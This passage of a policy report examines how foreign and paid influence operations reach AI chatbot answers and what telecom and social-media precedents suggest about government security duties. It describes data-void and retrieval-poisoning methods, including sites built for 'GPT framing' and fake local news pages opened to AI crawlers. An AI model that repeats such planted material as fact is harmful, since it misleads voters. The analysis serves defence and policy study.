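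The evidence against a campaign has two gaps. Jānis Sārts, who heads the Riga center, said in December that Latvia is no longer Russia's main target because Russia gains more from influencing larger allies, according to Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026). Seeing little sign of a campaign in Latvia that autumn is therefore weak evidence of what Russia could do in a country it cared more about. Also, shortly before the vote, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, another Russian state outlet. A drop that large in one assistant could hide a rise in the others in the combined figure.

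Even if search habits explain the result, Russia helped produce it. It has spent decades trying to reach Russian speakers abroad, and the assistants now pass on material from that effort. Waight and colleagues described a similar effect in Chinese training data, where media controls that a government had designed for people also gave it influence over models.

Claude's sudden change also shows how quickly a company can act. Propastop suggests that Anthropic altered its search or filtering system, but the reason is not public. Researchers at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) had already noted that "groomed" behavior may not last as developers update their models and guardrails. But a company that can drop two state outlets overnight without telling anyone can also restore them that way.

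Training a model to resist propaganda doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a 2026 benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language, described in The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, 60 models answered 75 questions based on 14 Russian propaganda narratives, apparently without searching the web. Claude models took the top places. But in Latvia, Claude cited hostile-state sources in two out of five Russian-language answers. These results don't contradict each other, because a model can cite a source without accepting its claims. They suggest that a model can recognize a propaganda line from memory and still present its publisher as an ordinary reference when a search returns it.

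### Questions about things that did not happen

The highest rates come from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that assesses websites for disinformation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) covers Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, from the French developer Mistral. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

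GDI built the questions from known data voids, choosing subjects that the Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover or ignore. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. The 70 percent figure therefore describes answers to questions about invented or neglected events. It can't be compared with the Latvian rates, which come from ordinary election questions, and it doesn't measure how often people ask about such events.

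"Repeated" covers both good and bad answers. Asked about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry, noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and said it could find no independent confirmation. A careful journalist would write roughly the same thing, but the answer still counts toward the 70 percent. Asked the same question, Mistral replied in one instance that Russia had taken the village, citing the ministry without a caveat.

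A more telling measure is how often a model presented the claim as true. Mistral did so in 48 percent of the answers that repeated a claim and Claude in 28 percent, or about a third of all Mistral's answers and a fifth of Claude's. Mistral's overall rate is close to what NewsGuard found in March 2025. The most likely reason is that both groups picked obscure stories, which newer models still handled poorly.

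GDI asked Mistral the Volnoye question eight times and got four kinds of answer, ranging from a flat statement that Russia held the village to a statement that no evidence supported the claim. Two people who ask on the same day may get opposite answers, and a researcher who asks only once may misjudge the model.

The tests also showed that studies that count only links, as many do, may miss some of what a model has read. Claude searched the web in two ways, and one produced no links, so GDI's researchers had to read the answers to work out where the information came from. Claude opened pages from RT, Sputnik and TASS, the main Russian state outlets. The researchers never saw Mistral do so, yet it stated more of the claims as fact, presumably because less familiar sites carried the same stories. GDI proposes exclusion lists of hostile sites as a partial remedy, but it has an interest in the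 idea because it has compiled such lists for advertisers.

Data-void questions can still matter even if they are rare. People often ask a chatbot whether a startling claim they have just seen is true, and in the first hours of a false story, that question falls in a data void.

### A false video in Texas

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people watched it in a day before the social network X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks, and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. The group had spread a similar false accusation against the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz in 2024.

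The next morning NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico. Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim without explaining that the accusation came from a fabricated video, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, who used to run the US intelligence office on foreign influence. The AI Overview also cited pages that did not mention the matter.

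In September, both companies had announced safeguards for the midterm elections. Microsoft had acknowledged then that election information "changes quickly" and can be incomplete or contested. The safeguards did not overcome this difficulty within the first day.

Brandt argues that a chatbot gives a falsehood the authority of an answer, which helps it reach a broader audience than a social media post could. The claim about authority is plausible, but nobody has published how many people asked about Talarico and got the false answer, and the number may be small beside the 850,000 who saw the video. Brandt also thinks it unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots or simply benefited from them. Search engines helped Kremlin stories in the same way in the previous decade.

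Talarico was not the only target. The Associated Press found that videos thought to be linked to Russia had misused real people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates (MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, 2026).

Of the recent cases, this one best fits the threat that motivates proposals for government protection, since it involved a hostile state, a fabricated story and an election under way. Even here, private researchers identified the group and published the finding. On the first morning, the chatbots' answers lacked a warning that no reliable outlet had confirmed the story, which a company can add without knowing who made the video.

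### A disclosed contract with an ally

Brad Parscale, a former manager of Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, has been overseeing websites that publish hundreds of posts supporting Israel's position on the war in Gaza. Most of the sites get a few hundred visitors a month. Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, created them under a $46.5 million contract with the Israeli government, according to the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, which carries an article from the news site Drop Site. One post claims that most journalists in Gaza had links to terrorist organizations.

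Parscale's firm put the purpose of its work for Israel in writing, whereas outsiders had to infer the Pravda network's purpose from its behavior. The firm's agreement promised websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The agreement is public because American law requires agents of foreign governments to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. Israel is a close American ally, the arrangement is open, and paying for favorable articles is legal.

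The effort's success is less certain than the article's headline suggests. Parscale's team told Axios that it was "seeing success" in getting AI systems to use its material but gave no data, and a contractor has an incentive to report success to a client. Drop Site itself analyzed chatbot answers and training data, and disinformation experts who reviewed the analysis agreed that the effort was having an effect. Drop Site and the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a more restrained American foreign policy, both criticize Israel's conduct of the war. The contract also pays for more than these websites, so $46.5 million overstates what Israel is spending on chatbots.

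A security agency that drew up a list of foreign propaganda sites for developers would have to decide whether to include these sites. Leaving them out would show that the agency had chosen sites based on American alliances rather than the methods they use, and the list would not protect users who ask about Gaza. Including them would mean naming an ally's lawful public relations work as a threat, which few administrations would want to do. A developer can avoid this foreign policy choice by asking whether a page was written mainly for machines and who paid for it, and applying the same test to Russian, Israeli and American material.

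Disclosure currently does little for the chatbot's user. The registration law also requires agents to label what they distribute for a foreign government, on the assumption that the reader will see the page. A chatbot that summarizes the page can omit the label and, judging by the Latvian figures, usually would.

### Local news sites with no known owner

Nobody has identified the sponsor in the third case. VisionHeight, an Israeli threat intelligence firm, found networks of websites posing as local news outlets, with names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". Its first count, in October, covered 37 sites in six states. CyberScoop's *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (2026) reports the firm's later finding that the operation extended to at least 14 states and 460 pages. The sites targeted House races in at least seven of those states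 and contests for offices such as secretary of state in others.

Each state had five or six sites, some presented as news and others as opinion, and they cited one another. The pages state hundreds of times in all that one candidate "is the stronger choice" for voters who care about a particular issue, such as housing or taxes. Many news organizations block AI companies' crawlers, but the operators of these sites configured them to let the major American ones in. Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate is better on housing is asking almost exactly the question that one of these pages was written to answer.

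Local elections suit this method because so few people write about them. A race for a state office may get only a handful of articles, so a few dozen pages can make up much of what a search finds. Chatbots also have to answer questions about local election procedures, which vary by state and often by county and can change between elections (ISD, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). In Li and colleagues' experiment with state media, a model's answers shifted toward whatever articles it could retrieve, so there is reason to expect some effect here too.

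There is little evidence of an actual effect. Most of VisionHeight's research concerned AI answers in Google search. The only other case the firm confirmed was in Perplexity, an AI search service, which cited "Tarheel State Report" as its first source for an answer. VisionHeight sells protection against such threats and did not say how many voters saw the answers.

VisionHeight does not attribute the sites to anyone, and the legal position depends on who owns them. A foreign government would be breaking the American law that forbids foreigners to spend money on US elections. The First Amendment would mostly protect an American donor or campaign, since "the stronger choice" is an opinion, and federal officials who asked a chatbot company to suppress it would themselves be interfering in an election. An agency would have to trace the money before it knew whether it had grounds to act, and the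 vote could easily be over by then. Perplexity doesn't face that delay, because pages that repeat one sentence hundreds of times, changing only the issue, are bad evidence about a candidate whoever paid for them.

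## What telecoms show about security duties and state access

Telephone companies are the oldest American example of private communications businesses with national security duties, and both sides of the argument over AI developers cite them. Supporters of closer ties point out that no carrier can defend itself against a foreign intelligence service alone, and that officials have worked with the phone companies for decades without running them. Opponents reply that the same relationship helped the government collect Americans' communications without warrants after 2001, and that Congress then shielded the companies from lawsuits. Both accounts are accurate, but the two sides disagree about whether a country can get the security benefits of this relationship without the surveillance.

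### Partners since 1984

Communications is one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, with CISA as its lead agency, so phone companies already have the status that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants for AI developers. The government's partnership with the industry is much older than CISA. When an antitrust settlement broke up AT&T's monopoly in 1984, the government could no longer arrange emergency service by calling one company. It set up the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications, where officials and carriers' staff worked together. In 2000 the center also became the industry's information-sharing center, Comm-ISAC.

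The government can also influence who owns a carrier. A company needs permission from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to connect calls between the United States and other countries. If the applicant has substantial foreign owners, the FCC usually consults Team Telecom, a group of security agencies led by the Justice Department. Team Telecom can recommend refusal or set conditions, and some conditions have served surveillance as well as security. In 2003, a Singaporean company was buying into Global Crossing, an operator of undersea cables. The Washington Post later reported that the security agreement required a team of American citizens with clearances, whose job included quickly answering government requests for access.

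The FCC bases its equipment bans on a "Covered List" of products that national security agencies consider too risky, and in 2022 it stopped approving new devices from the Chinese makers Huawei and ZTE. Congress also pays smaller carriers to remove such equipment. It first set aside $1.9 billion, but that covered well under half the cost, so it added about $3 billion in December 2024.

These controls have gaps. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC refused or revoked permits for the American subsidiaries of three Chinese state carriers. The House Select Committee on China found in *Stranger Pings* (2026) that all three had kept equipment and connections inside American data centers, because losing a permit stops a company from selling certain services but doesn't require it to remove its equipment. China Telecom's subsidiary still had equipment at ten sites, and an employee testified that about a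 quarter of its transmission hardware came from Huawei.

*Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the companies' networks appeared in routes to servers used in Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking campaign against American carriers. This suggests a link, but the committee claims only that the leftover equipment could have helped the hackers. Chinese experts quoted by the state-run Global Times dismissed even that claim as lacking technical evidence (Chen, 2026, *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence*).

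### The wiretap law of 1994

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) is the government's most direct demand on phone companies. Police used to tap a phone by attaching equipment to its line, but digital switching was making that harder. Congress therefore required carriers to build networks that can respond to a lawful order by intercepting one subscriber's communications, isolating the data on who is calling whom, and delivering both to the government. Carriers must be able to do this without alerting the subscriber or exposing anyone else's calls.

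The act also limits the government. The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) explains that the act gives law enforcement no power to require or forbid a particular network design, and that a carrier complies if it follows a published industry standard. Section 105 allows a wiretap on the carrier's switching premises only with a court order or other lawful authorization, and only if one of the carrier's employees takes part, so an agent can't switch on a tap alone from a government office.

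CALEA exempts "information services", which almost certainly include chatbots, so it does not require AI developers to build wiretap access into their products. They still have to answer warrants for stored conversations, as other online companies do. The exemption may not be secure, because the FCC has extended the act before without a vote in Congress. In 2005 it applied the act to broadband providers and internet telephone services, reasoning that they were replacing ordinary phone lines.

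Engineers have long warned that anyone who breaks into a wiretap system can use it. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders turned on the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's switches and listened to the calls of about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

### Salt Typhoon

In early October 2024 news organizations reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into American phone and internet companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2024) says China is interested in these networks because other industries depend on them and because the data inside them is valuable in itself. The hackers got into at least nine American providers and some of the systems that carriers use to handle court-ordered wiretaps, according to Defense One (2025). SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable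 to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) names AT&T, Verizon, Viasat, Charter and Windstream among the victims.

The hackers stole call records, accessed the private communications of selected political figures and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A foreign intelligence service could use the surveillance information to learn which of its agents the FBI had found. Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, was among the people whose phones the hackers targeted.

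No public evidence shows that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems. The FCC attributes the breaches to publicly known software flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The systems CALEA required carriers to maintain were therefore probably not how the hackers got in, but they were valuable targets once the hackers were inside.

The outcome also depended on each company's own work. T-Mobile had the same lead agency and faced the same hackers as its rivals. Its security staff spent months looking for suspicious activity and caught the intruders early. Its security chief and three colleagues then went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and shut the hackers out by cutting a cable, SC Media reports.

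The government's copy of wiretap data has proved no safer. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage surveillance, and it later classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) links the hackers to China. Proposals to store developers' incident reports, test results or copies of models with federal agencies need to account for the risk of similar breaches.

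### The report that CISA kept back

In June 2022, two years before the Salt Typhoon story broke, a report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks and concluded that outsiders could compromise them from anywhere in the world. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, describes how CISA withheld the unclassified report for four years despite pressure from Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued for the report and published it on 19 November 2026. According to EPIC, the report covers weaknesses in Signaling System 7 (SS7), an old protocol that phone networks use to exchange information about calls, and in a newer one called Diameter.

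Publication in 2022 probably would not have prevented the hacks, though Senator Ron Wyden, who had pressed for it, argues that it would have given Congress time to do so by setting mandatory standards. Former officials told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 only for some early reconnaissance and got into the networks by other means. Congress has also not passed such standards in the two years since the hacks became public.

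CISA's own defense of the delay is weaker. A spokeswoman told Nextgov/FCW that the report relied on vulnerabilities dating back to the mid-1990s (*Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report*, 2025). If so, the carriers had left known weaknesses in place for almost thirty years, and for most of that time the sector had a lead agency and an information-sharing center. Developers who joined a similar system could expect warnings, but they shouldn't assume that it would make their competitors act on them or that the public would learn what the agency knew.

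### A security duty that lasted ten months

On 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration, the FCC ruled that CALEA already required carriers to protect their networks. It reasoned that if the act lets only authorized people intercept calls, carriers must keep everyone else out. The FCC added that a carrier would be unlikely to comply without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also proposed rules that would have required a wide range of communications companies to write and carry out security plans. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) describes both steps as an explicit response to the hackers' access to wiretap data.

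Three trade associations for the carriers asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling. The FCC, under new leadership, withdrew it on 20 November 2025 by two votes to one and dropped the proposed rules. It now held that section 105 covers only a carrier's "switching premises", not its whole network. It also held that "interception" means capturing communications in transit, whereas much of the ruling concerned stored data. The FCC further concluded that it could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, which require public comment, and that the ruling had left carriers unsure which weaknesses to fix first.

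The legal objections have merit, because a clause about who may switch on a wiretap is a weak basis for a general cybersecurity duty. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, read the clause as a real obligation to keep intruders out. Her better argument, in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), is that she had proposed a bipartisan rulemaking that would have fixed the faults the majority complained of. The majority declined, and the FCC adopted no binding rule to replace the old one.

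After rescinding its January ruling, the FCC relied on carriers' promises to patch flaws faster, review who has access to what and search their networks for intruders. The leading carriers also set up a new information-sharing center, the C2 ISAC. The trade groups' *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (USTelecom, 2025) argues that the ruling had only hindered providers' efforts to keep networks safe.

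The trade groups say that sharing helped after the breaches. Some carriers gave evidence to federal agencies, which then helped other carriers expel the hackers, according to the groups. Outsiders cannot confirm how complete the cleanup was. In June 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell asked AT&T and Verizon for proof that they had removed the intruders, and five months later she had still received no documents. The order that withdrew the ruling concedes that hackers were still exploiting some of the vulnerabilities.

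The federal government thus still sets no minimum cybersecurity standards for phone companies. Senator Wyden's office complained about this in *Wyden Places Hold on Top Cybersecurity Nominee*. Carriers must meet securities disclosure rules and some state laws, but, as Gomez points out, those did not address the flaws that Salt Typhoon used. For AI developers, this history supports the advocates of targeted duties on two points. Forty years of partnership did not get default passwords changed everywhere, and Congress would have to write the duties into law, because a duty that an agency reads into an old statute can disappear with the next election.

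### Warrantless surveillance and the 2008 immunity

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to collect some of Americans' international calls and emails, and bulk records of their domestic calls, without the court orders required by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. AT&T and other large carriers cooperated, with written assurances from the government that the program was lawful. Most of their customers knew nothing about it until The New York Times revealed part of it in December 2005. The next year Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described a locked room in the company's San Francisco building where equipment copied internet traffic for the NSA.

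At least one carrier, Qwest, refused to give the NSA call records because the agency had no court order, according to a lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio. Nacchio later claimed that the government had punished Qwest by withholding contracts, but he was then fighting insider trading charges, on which a jury convicted him.

The NSA's surveillance program bypassed the wiretap process that Congress had designed in CALEA, which requires lawful authorization and gives a carrier grounds to refuse without it. The program relied instead on private requests and the carriers' willingness to help. Neither the sector partnership nor the wiretap law compelled the carriers to cooperate, so the case doesn't show that security duties lead to surveillance. It does suggest that a company with long and friendly ties to the security agencies will find it hard to refuse an improper request,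 which is one of the routes to state capture that opponents of designation fear.

Customers filed dozens of lawsuits. In 2006 a federal judge in San Francisco refused to dismiss the leading case against AT&T, reasoning that no sensible company could have believed the alleged program was legal. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which required courts to dismiss a case if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request stating that the president had authorized the surveillance and that it was lawful. The judge dismissed the suits in 2009, an appeals court upheld the immunity, and no court ever decided whether the companies had broken the law.

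Supporters of the immunity argued that the carriers had acted in good faith in an emergency, and that ruinous damages would make companies refuse lawful requests in the next one. That is a fair point about blame, but customers could not object to surveillance they didn't know about. Only the companies could refuse, and by granting immunity Congress had shown them that they didn't need to.

AI developers also want legal protection for sharing information with the government. They have a good case for protection when they share evidence about attackers, but that case does not extend to handing over customers' conversations. A statute can protect the first kind of sharing without protecting the second.

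The 2008 act also created Section 702, which lets the government order American communications companies to turn over the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Messages from Americans who write to those foreigners are collected too. Google, Microsoft and other online companies have received such orders for years. Designated or not, a developer that stores its users' chats may well fall within the law, particularly since Congress widened the definition of a covered company in 2024.

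By December 2026 Congress was trying to reinstate the authority. Newsroom America's *EPIC Releases CISA Report Confirming Critical Vulnerabilities in U.S. Telecom Networks* (2026) reports EPIC's view that the program continues only because of a single surveillance court opinion. EPIC has sued the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for a copy of that opinion. Jay Clayton, who heads the office, also leads the Super Intelligence Force, which has told AI developers to report their incidents.

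### Britain's binding duties

The United Kingdom chose to impose security duties by law, an approach the FCC abandoned. A government review in 2019 found that phone companies had too little commercial reason to invest in security, and Parliament responded with the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. The act requires providers to identify and reduce the risk of security compromises and to prepare for them. Regulations and a code of practice give the details. For example, providers must control who can reach a network's most sensitive functions and keep records of that access for at least 13 months.

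The code sorts companies by revenue. Those with more than £1 billion a year had to take the first measures by March 2024 and have until 2028 for the last ones, while the smallest have no fixed timetable. The telecoms regulator, Ofcom, can demand documents, inspect premises and fine a company up to 10 percent of its turnover. The National Cyber Security Centre advises on threats but doesn't impose penalties. Under the same act, ministers ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

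The code addresses the FCC's complaint that a general duty leaves companies guessing, because it sets out what they must do and by when, and the tiers spare small firms the full burden. It is much harder to tell whether the code has made British networks safer. British officials said in August 2025 that they had seen related Chinese activity in the UK, and there is no public count of breaches to allow a comparison with the United States. Many of the deadlines also fell after Salt Typhoon had begun. As with the EU's AI Act, it is too early to tell whether the duties stop a determined state.

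The British system doesn't limit the state's own access, either. The act's definition of a security compromise excludes interception that surveillance law permits. A separate 2016 law lets ministers secretly order a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. In February 2025 newspapers reported that the government had used this power to demand access to Apple users' encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. An outside regulator can enforce security duties on companies while another part of the government weakens their security.

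Ofcom enforces both telecoms security rules and the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires online services, including some chatbots, to deal with illegal material and content harmful to children. Combining these roles would cause trouble in an American version for AI, because a company that answers to one office for both its network security and its content may hesitate to contest its decisions on either.

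### Carrying speech and producing it

A phone company plays no part in what its customers say to each other, and American law has long required it to serve them all on equal terms. A chatbot writes its own answers, which its developer has shaped through the choice of training data and through post-training. A government with power over a phone company can listen to conversations or cut them off, but with similar power over an AI developer, it could also change what millions of people read.

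State access to AI is therefore more dangerous than the telecom record suggests. AT&T's cooperation after 2001 invaded its customers' privacy, but it didn't alter what their friends told them on the phone. It also left physical traces, which allowed Klein to expose it. A small change to a model's post-training would leave nothing that a technician could photograph, and the people who made it might describe it as a routine correction.

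But carriers can also interfere with content. One of the three Chinese companies investigated by the House Select Committee on China had contracts that barred American customers from broadcasting political news in violation of Chinese state law. The rule of equal service exists partly to prevent this, and it has no equivalent for chatbots. A carrier can treat two callers alike without judging either one, but a model asked about Taiwan's status has to respond in some way, and an instruction to be neutral doesn't determine how.

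The lessons about theft and break-ins carry over much better, because they don't depend on who wrote the words. A developer's stored chats resemble a carrier's call records, and its model weights need the same routine protection as a carrier's switches: timely patching, strong logins, limited access, and logs of what people with access do. Inspectors can check these protections without reading the model's answers. Developers also have an advantage, since they are few and their systems are new, while carriers run equipment acquired over several decades and many mergers.

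The ownership reviews and equipment bans used in telecoms also work in part for AI developers. State-backed funds from the Persian Gulf have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and the government can ask what access or influence their shares give them, as it does with telecom carriers. It can also keep suspect hardware out of the data centers that hold model weights. Neither tool is suited to keeping propaganda out of training data, because excluding a website removes its account of events from what the model learns, whereas banning a router doesn't restrict any particular viewpoint.

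CALEA shows that a system built for one government's access becomes a target for others, which is a strong reason never to require a hidden channel into a model or its users' chats. The law also includes a useful safeguard by requiring a carrier's own employee to take part in every wiretap. A similar rule for AI would stop officials from reading chats or changing a model without the company's knowledge, but it would protect users only if the company could refuse an unlawful request and report it to a court.

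The agencies that help a company defend itself may also depend on its cooperation. The FBI and the NSA helped the carriers respond to Salt Typhoon, and both depend on carriers for surveillance. The NSA is in a similar position with AI, because its director decides which models need review before release, and news reports describe the agency using Anthropic's Mythos. An agency that relies on a company has reason to go easy on its failures, and the company has reason to accommodate the agency in return.

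## What social media platforms and election systems show about sharing threat intelligence

After Russian operatives used fake social media accounts to influence the 2016 presidential election, American agencies and platforms built channels for warning each other about foreign campaigns. These channels are the closest precedent for government help for AI developers in keeping foreign propaganda out of their models' answers, because they connected security agencies with companies that shape what millions of people read. But the channels broke down after critics spent years calling them disguised censorship, and in 2025 the federal government closed or shrank most of the units involved. The lesson for AI depends on whether the problem was sharing information at all or sharing it without rules.

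### Lists of accounts

The fullest public account of this sharing is *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice's Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024), by the department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. Officials told the inspectors that before 2016 the FBI talked to social media companies mostly about fraud, terrorism and crimes against children. In 2017 the FBI created the Foreign Influence Task Force to find and counter covert foreign campaigns. The companies complained at first that the FBI offered classified material, which few of their employees were cleared to see, and asked for data while giving little back.

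From 2018 the task force gave companies unclassified lists of internet addresses, account names, email addresses and websites that it had linked to foreign operatives. Much of the information came from other intelligence agencies, which edited it to protect their sources. Each company then decided whether the accounts broke its own rules, such as a ban on false identities. If a company found related accounts, the FBI could get a court order for their details, which might lead to another tip. FBI staff also met each company separately every quarter, so that companies did not have to discuss their weaknesses in front of competitors. In the three months before the November 2020 election, they held 29 meetings with 13 companies.

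CISA mostly supported election officials, but in 2018 and 2020 it also forwarded their complaints about false voting information to social media platforms, a practice known as switchboarding. In 2020 Stanford University, the University of Washington, Graphika and DFRLab ran the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to the platforms. By the partnership's count, the platforms labeled, removed or blocked about a third of the links it reported.

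The FBI's lists identified foreign operatives, while many of the posts that CISA and the university researchers passed on came from Americans. Critics later attacked both as a single system, although a list of foreign accounts raises far fewer free speech problems than a complaint about a voter's post.

### What the tips achieved

FBI tips led social media platforms to remove accounts. Facebook blocked about 115 accounts on the eve of the 2018 midterms, and Twitter removed about 130 Iranian accounts around the first presidential debate of 2020. In 2024, X closed 968 accounts that the Justice Department had linked to Russian intelligence and the state broadcaster RT, according to The New York Times' *FBI resumes flagging foreign disinformation to social media giants* (2024). Meta also used an FBI tip that year to remove a network that disparaged Ukraine, Poland and the European Union.

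The best example is from October 2020, when Iranian hackers sent American voters threatening messages, using data stolen from a state's voter website, and posted a video on social media that purported to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right American group. The FBI gave the platform technical details that helped it find and remove the video. National officials publicly blamed Iran about a day after the messages went out, and prosecutors later charged two Iranians. CISA also helped put the intelligence into terms that election officials could act on, according to KQ2, a Missouri television station.

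Representatives of the four companies the inspectors interviewed were generally satisfied with the arrangement. But they were talking to the department that can investigate them, so what they did with the tips is stronger evidence than their praise. One company told the FBI it had taken no action, and another removed some of the accounts but kept others because they had broken no rules. These refusals suggest that the companies felt free to say no, at least in the records the inspectors sampled.

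It is much harder to show that removing the accounts changed what voters believed. In a 2023 *Nature Communications* paper, Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1 percent of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russia's 2016 accounts, and found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The Iranian case is more persuasive because voters were receiving threats, and quickly exposing the operation let them know the threats were false.

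### A warning about a theme

FBI officials described their method as "actor-driven", meaning that they tracked foreign operatives and did not monitor opinions. The inspectors found that this was mostly true, but that the FBI sometimes also shared themes. On 13 October 2020 it sent ten documents to six companies, and the material on Iran included hashtags it expected Iranian operatives to use. Companies had asked for this kind of help. But Americans can use the same hashtags, so a warning about a theme can affect people with no connection to a foreign government.

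The FBI had also spent much of 2020 warning platforms about a possible "hack-and-leak" operation, in which foreign hackers would release stolen documents before the election. On 14 October the *New York Post* published a story drawing on emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son. Twitter blocked links to the story and Facebook limited its spread. The laptop was not a Russian fabrication, and the FBI had held it since December 2019.

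House Republicans concluded that the FBI had prepared the companies to suppress a true story. Former Twitter executives testified in 2023 that no official had told them to block it. Both can be right, because a company that expects a Russian leak may treat a genuine leak as Russian without being told to. A list of foreign accounts would not have had this effect, because the *Post* is an American newspaper and would not have been on it. An AI developer would face a similar risk if officials warned it about a claim that Russia was promoting. Its model might then dismiss the claim even when an American newspaper had good evidence for it.

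### What the Supreme Court decided

*The Supreme Court rules on the government pressuring websites to moderate content* (Bomboy, 2024) describes a lawsuit that Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users brought against the Biden administration over its contacts with platforms. The dispute began with posts about Covid and the 2020 election. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that the FBI had probably coerced the platforms. The court could not say that the FBI's messages were plainly threatening, but it reasoned that a company could feel threatened by a removal request from an agency with power over it. The Justice Department disagreed. The FBI stopped its quarterly meetings with the platforms because of the lawsuit.

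In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Murthy v. Missouri*. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murthy v. Missouri*, so it never decided whether officials had broken the law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion required the plaintiffs to trace a particular restriction to a particular official and to show that such a restriction was likely to happen again. This was difficult because the platforms had often restricted similar posts before any official contacted them. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the pressure was subtle but coercive.

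Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concludes that the decision made backdoor censorship much harder to challenge. Challenges would be even harder with AI, because a publisher may never learn that a developer dropped its site from the training data, let alone that an official suggested it, whereas social media users can at least see that their posts are gone.

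*NRA v. Vullo*, which the Court had decided unanimously a month earlier, directly addressed coercion. Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, allegedly told an insurer that it could avoid liability for unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may try to persuade a company, but they may not threaten it or offer it leniency to suppress someone else's speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) traces this principle to a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and police checked whether they had complied.

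Courts consider an official's tone, power over the company and mention of consequences, and whether the company perceived a threat. The Supreme Court treated these factors as guideposts. It assumed the NRA's allegations were true, without finding that Vullo had done what the group alleged. According to the reference article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the appeals court later gave Vullo immunity because the law had not been clear at the time. The law was unclear partly because the pressure concerned insurance and not a publisher or another conduit for speech. An official who pressed a developer about its chatbot's answers would probably find that defense harder to use.

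Ordinary tips remain lawful under the rulings. Even FIRE, a free speech group that campaigns against informal government pressure on platforms, accepts that many contacts between officials and companies are constitutional and asks agencies to be open about them. A Cato Institute commentary argues that people can challenge government demands only if they know about them, and most platforms don't tell users when an official has complained.

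### Rules after six years

The FBI shared tips for about six years before it had a written policy for doing so. The procedure it adopted in February 2024 sets criteria for what agents may share, requires supervisors to approve each disclosure and adds standard wording on free speech. The Daily Signal's *Is FBI Still Colluding With Big Tech to Interfere in Our Elections?* reports that agents must have "specific, credible, and articulable facts" tying an account to a foreign actor. The article, published by a conservative outlet, casts doubt on whether the rules changed much. Agents must also make clear that the company need not act.

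These are sensible rules, but the FBI classified the procedure, so the public could not see the safeguards meant to reassure it. The Justice Department did not promise to make the procedure public until the inspector general criticized the secrecy, according to Just Security's *Dept of Justice Promises to Declassify Standard Operating Procedure*. The FBI then resumed sharing, and the system operated with written limits for only one national election.

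### The closures of 2025

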